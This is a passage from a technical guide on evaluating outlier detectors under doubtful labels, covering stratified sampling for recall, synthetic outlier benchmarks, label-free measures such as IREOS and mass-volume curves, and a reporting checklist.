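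A's list contains 40 outliers, so its recall is about 40/63, or 0.63. Dividing by the 48 outliers on the two lists would have given 0.83, which is too high. The estimate is imprecise because three outliers in the sample are consistent with anything from 4 to 40 among the 935 images, so A's recall could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.77. The ranking of the detectors is less uncertain because B's 36 outliers are divided by the same total.

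Sampling more heavily where outliers are likely makes the estimate more precise. Suppose 12 of the 15 missed outliers are among the next 135 images in the ranking and three are among the other 800. Reviewers could check two-thirds of the 135 and one-eighth of the 800, which takes 190 checks. Each outlier they find in the first group then counts as 1.5 outliers, and each one they find in the second counts as 8. The standard error of the estimated total falls from about 8 to about 5 with almost the same number of checks.

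Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz proposed sampling of this kind for search engines in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*. *Unbiased Comparative Evaluation of Ranking Functions* (2016) builds on random sampling to compare ranking systems. The method requires every item to have some chance of selection and that chance to be recorded. The same sample can then also be used to score a later detector without the bias of a pool, though not very precisely if few of that detector's top items were selected.

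### Synthetic outliers

Researchers who create artificial outliers know which items they are, so they don't need reviewers to find them. But a detector that finds artificial outliers may not find real ones.

One of the most careful attempts is by Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data*. They took 19 real datasets and fitted a statistical model to the items labelled clean in each. They drew new clean items from that model, then altered it in a known way to produce outliers, which made up 5% of each synthetic dataset. There were three types:

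- Local outliers lie just outside a cluster of clean items. The model describes each cluster as a bell-shaped cloud, and Steinbuss and Böhm multiplied its variance by five, which makes it a little over twice as wide.
- Dependency outliers have ordinary values in an unusual combination, like a very tall person with a very low weight. The model draws each feature from its usual distribution but ignores the relations between features.
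- Global outliers are spread evenly over the whole range of the data and slightly beyond it, so most are far from any clean item.

Steinbuss and Böhm checked whether their synthetic clean items were realistic by training a classifier to tell them from real outliers, then testing it on real data. When the synthetic items came from the best model, the classifier usually did about as well as one trained on real clean items. Replacing the real outliers with synthetic ones made the classifier much worse. They don't count this as a failure, since they wanted outliers with known properties rather than copies of the real ones.

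The ranking of the detectors depended on the type of outlier. On global outliers, it was similar to the ranking on the real data, where Isolation Forest and a nearest-neighbour method did well. The local outlier factor with five neighbours was worst on global outliers but best on the other two types. On dependency outliers, Isolation Forest and the methods that used 100 neighbours had an AP close to chance.

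The ranking of detectors can also reverse from one type of real outlier to another. Impiö and colleagues sorted the faulty photographs in their insect collection by type and compared two methods. For photographs showing forceps, the method based on image features had an AUROC of 0.91 and the one based on the animal's size had 0.47. For animals filed under the wrong group, the figures were 0.32 and 0.93. A single average over synthetic outliers therefore depends heavily on the chosen mix of types.

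Steinbuss and Böhm point out further limits. Their generated data may favour detectors that use the same statistical models that generated it. Wrong labels can also still affect the method, because it fits the model to items labelled clean. They noticed an obvious outlier among the items labelled clean in Wilt, a dataset for finding diseased trees in satellite images. Mislabelled outliers like this one can make the model generate "clean" items where none belong.

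Synthetic outliers may be more useful for choosing a detector's settings than for measuring how good it is. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) describes a way to choose settings with as few as ten normal images. The method turns some of the images into artificial anomalies, for instance by cutting out a patch and pasting it elsewhere, and uses the rest as the clean items.

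Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, used an image-editing model to add defects of graded severity to pictures of good parts, and chose a version of PatchCore for each MVTec AD category by its score on these pictures. The AUROC gap between their choices and the best possible ones was about half the gap left by using the best single version for every category. Pröll and colleagues stress that the synthetic set must include faint defects. In a separate test on turbine parts, their detector had an AUROC of 0.98 on synthetic images but had difficulty with the faint defects. If every synthetic defect is obvious, most versions will score near 1, leaving little basis for choosing between them.

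High scores on synthetic outliers are weak evidence that a detector will find real ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) studies a detector trained with synthetic anomalies. The detector's precision-recall scores were usually perfect on validation data with known and synthetic anomalies, but could be low on unfamiliar real anomalies.

Planted errors and human review can also complement each other. Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, tested programs that look for wrong labels around objects in photographs. They planted four kinds of error in nearly clean data, where they could measure recall because they could count every miss. On ordinary datasets, they reviewed 200 of their program's suggestions per dataset, and up to 71.5% were right. This review measured precision on real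 errors, but it couldn't measure recall because nobody knew all the real errors.

### Measures that need no labels

Another approach is to judge a detector's scores from the data alone. This requires a general idea of what makes an item an outlier, so the measure favors detectors based on the same idea.

IREOS (Internal, Relative Evaluation of Outlier Solutions) is based on separation. Marques, Campello and colleagues (2020), in *Internal Evaluation of Unsupervised Outlier Detection*, start from the intuition that an outlier is easier to separate from the other items than a clean item is. For each item, they train a classifier to tell that item from all the rest and measure how wide a gap it can leave around the boundary. They repeat this with boundaries of varying flexibility and average the results. A detector's IREOS score is then

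IREOS = sum of (weight × separability) / sum of weights

where an item's weight is its outlier score after rescaling. A detector does well if its high scores go to items that are easy to separate.

Marques and colleagues compared IREOS with AUROC on 27 real datasets. For each dataset, they took ten sets of outlier scores, from very good to very bad, and measured the rank correlation between the two measures, which is 1 when they order the sets identically. With a fast version of IREOS and its recommended general setting, the median correlation was 0.72, with values above 0.5 on 22 datasets and below zero on three. On 30 synthetic datasets, the two measures agreed perfectly.

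These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The ten sets of scores were spread evenly from best to worst, whereas a researcher usually must choose between detectors of similar quality. Marques and colleagues also picked the versions of the datasets whose labels agreed most with existing detectors. On the synthetic data, they made the worse sets by swapping the scores of outliers and clean items in a perfect ranking, which is an unusually simple kind of mistake.

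On Wilt, the correlation was −0.90, so IREOS tended to score detectors higher when they did worse on the labels. Most of the diseased trees lie in the densest part of the data and are hard to separate. IREOS can only measure unusual appearance, so it is a poor guide when the labels record something else, such as an unusual origin. Its results also depend on whether the user allows for small groups of similar outliers. On Isolet, a dataset of spoken letters, IREOS without this allowance gave its highest score to the worst of the ten sets, with an AUROC of 0.12. With the allowance, the full version gave its highest score to the best set, with an AUROC of 1.00.

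Marques and colleagues admit that a detector could get the highest possible IREOS score by giving the most separable item a weight of 1 and every other item 0, even if it missed all the other outliers. They consider this unlikely in practice because nobody designs detectors to do this, but the possibility is a reason not to tune a detector on IREOS.

They also suggest applying IREOS to the benchmark's own labels, as if the labels were a detector's output. A low value means that the labelled outliers don't stand out. This is a useful warning before anyone runs a comparison, although it can't show whether the labels are wrong or the outliers merely look ordinary.

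Mass-volume curves are based on density. A detector's score cutoff separates a normal region from the rest of the space of possible items. The curve gives the volume of the normal region that contains a given share of the data, such as 90%, and smaller is better. In the factory example, a detector whose region runs from 9.8 to 10.3 mm beats one that needs 9.0 to 11.0 mm to include the same share of parts. The related excess-mass curve subtracts a penalty proportional to the region's volume from the share of the data inside it, so larger is better. *Mass Volume Curves and Anomaly Ranking* (2017) states that the goal is to rank items in the same order as their density.

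In *How to Evaluate the Quality of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Algorithms?*, Goix (2016) tested the excess-mass and mass-volume curves with three detectors on 12 datasets, giving 36 pairs of detectors to rank. Excess mass agreed with AUROC on 28 pairs (78%) and with the area under the precision-recall curve on 29 (81%). Mass-volume agreed with them on 75% and 72% of pairs, respectively. Random ordering would agree on about 50%.

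In this test, Goix trained the detectors and computed the curves on clean items only, so somebody had to know which items were clean. Goix's conclusion that labels are almost unnecessary therefore goes too far. When outliers stayed in the data, the agreement was slightly lower, at 77% rather than 82% of the pairs on which the two labelled measures agreed. Volume is also very hard to estimate when items have many features, so Goix retrains each detector on random groups of five features and averages the results. This can miss outliers that are unusual only in a combination of more than five features.

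Steinbuss and Böhm give another reason for caution. They generated their own data, so they knew its true density. The detector whose scores followed that density most closely was not the best at finding outliers.

*A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), the largest comparison of these measures, found little value in any of them. The study ran 297 versions of eight detectors on 39 datasets and used each measure to choose one version per dataset.

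| How the version was chosen | Mean AP |
|---|---|
| At random from all 297 | 0.342 |
| Excess mass | 0.322 |
| IREOS | 0.335 |
| Closest agreement with the other versions (best variant) | 0.404 |
| Isolation Forest with random settings | 0.399 |

Choosing a detector version with IREOS, excess mass or mass-volume was not significantly better than choosing at random. Choosing the version that agreed most with the others was better than chance but not significantly better than running Isolation Forest. IREOS also took more than 16 days on the largest dataset, although Marques and colleagues had already published much faster approximations.

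The study is strong evidence against relying on IREOS to pick one version from a large set. It is weaker evidence about mass-volume and excess mass, because Ma and colleagues seem to have tested different measures. Goix measures the volume of a region in the space of the data, which depends only on how a detector orders the items. Ma and colleagues describe measuring the length of an interval of scores, which changes if a detector merely rescales its output.

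Newer results in narrower settings are more encouraging. *Can We Predict kNN-Based Anomalous Sound Detection Performance from Embedding-Space Geometry?* (2026) chose among 208 systems for detecting faulty machines by sound. Choosing a system only by how much its scores varied across normal recordings beat a random choice by 2.4 percentage points. Choosing the system with the best results on labelled data from related machines gained 3.6 points, and some methods based on artificial anomalies did better than that on the final test sets. For medical images, *AUCp* (2026) computes an ordinary AUROC against imperfect stand-in labels. In tests on seven datasets, choosing a model this way was more reliable than choosing by reconstruction error.

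*What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* compared eight detectors for unusual graphs and found that the best label-free rules for choosing which stage of training to use scored about four points below a choice based on the test labels. The higher figure isn't a fair estimate of performance, because a real user wouldn't have those labels. A paper that tunes one detector on test labels and another without them can therefore show a four-point lead for the first even if the two are equally good.

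### A reporting checklist

A report comparing outlier detectors on doubtful labels should include:

1. The written definition of an outlier, where the labels came from, and the rule that turned reviewers' votes into labels.
2. The base rate, and the estimated error rate for each kind of label, with the number of randomly chosen items behind each estimate.
3. How the researchers chose each detector's settings, and whether they used test labels to do it.
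4. P@N at several list lengths, with a reason for the main one, and at least one measure of the whole ranking.
5. The difference between detectors with a bootstrap interval, and the number of label changes that would reverse their order.
6. Which items people reviewed, whether they knew the source, and the results on the old labels and the new ones.
7. The share of each detector's list that nobody has checked, and the range of scores those items allow.
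8. Results on synthetic outliers, by type, and from label-free measures, both kept apart from the results on real labels.
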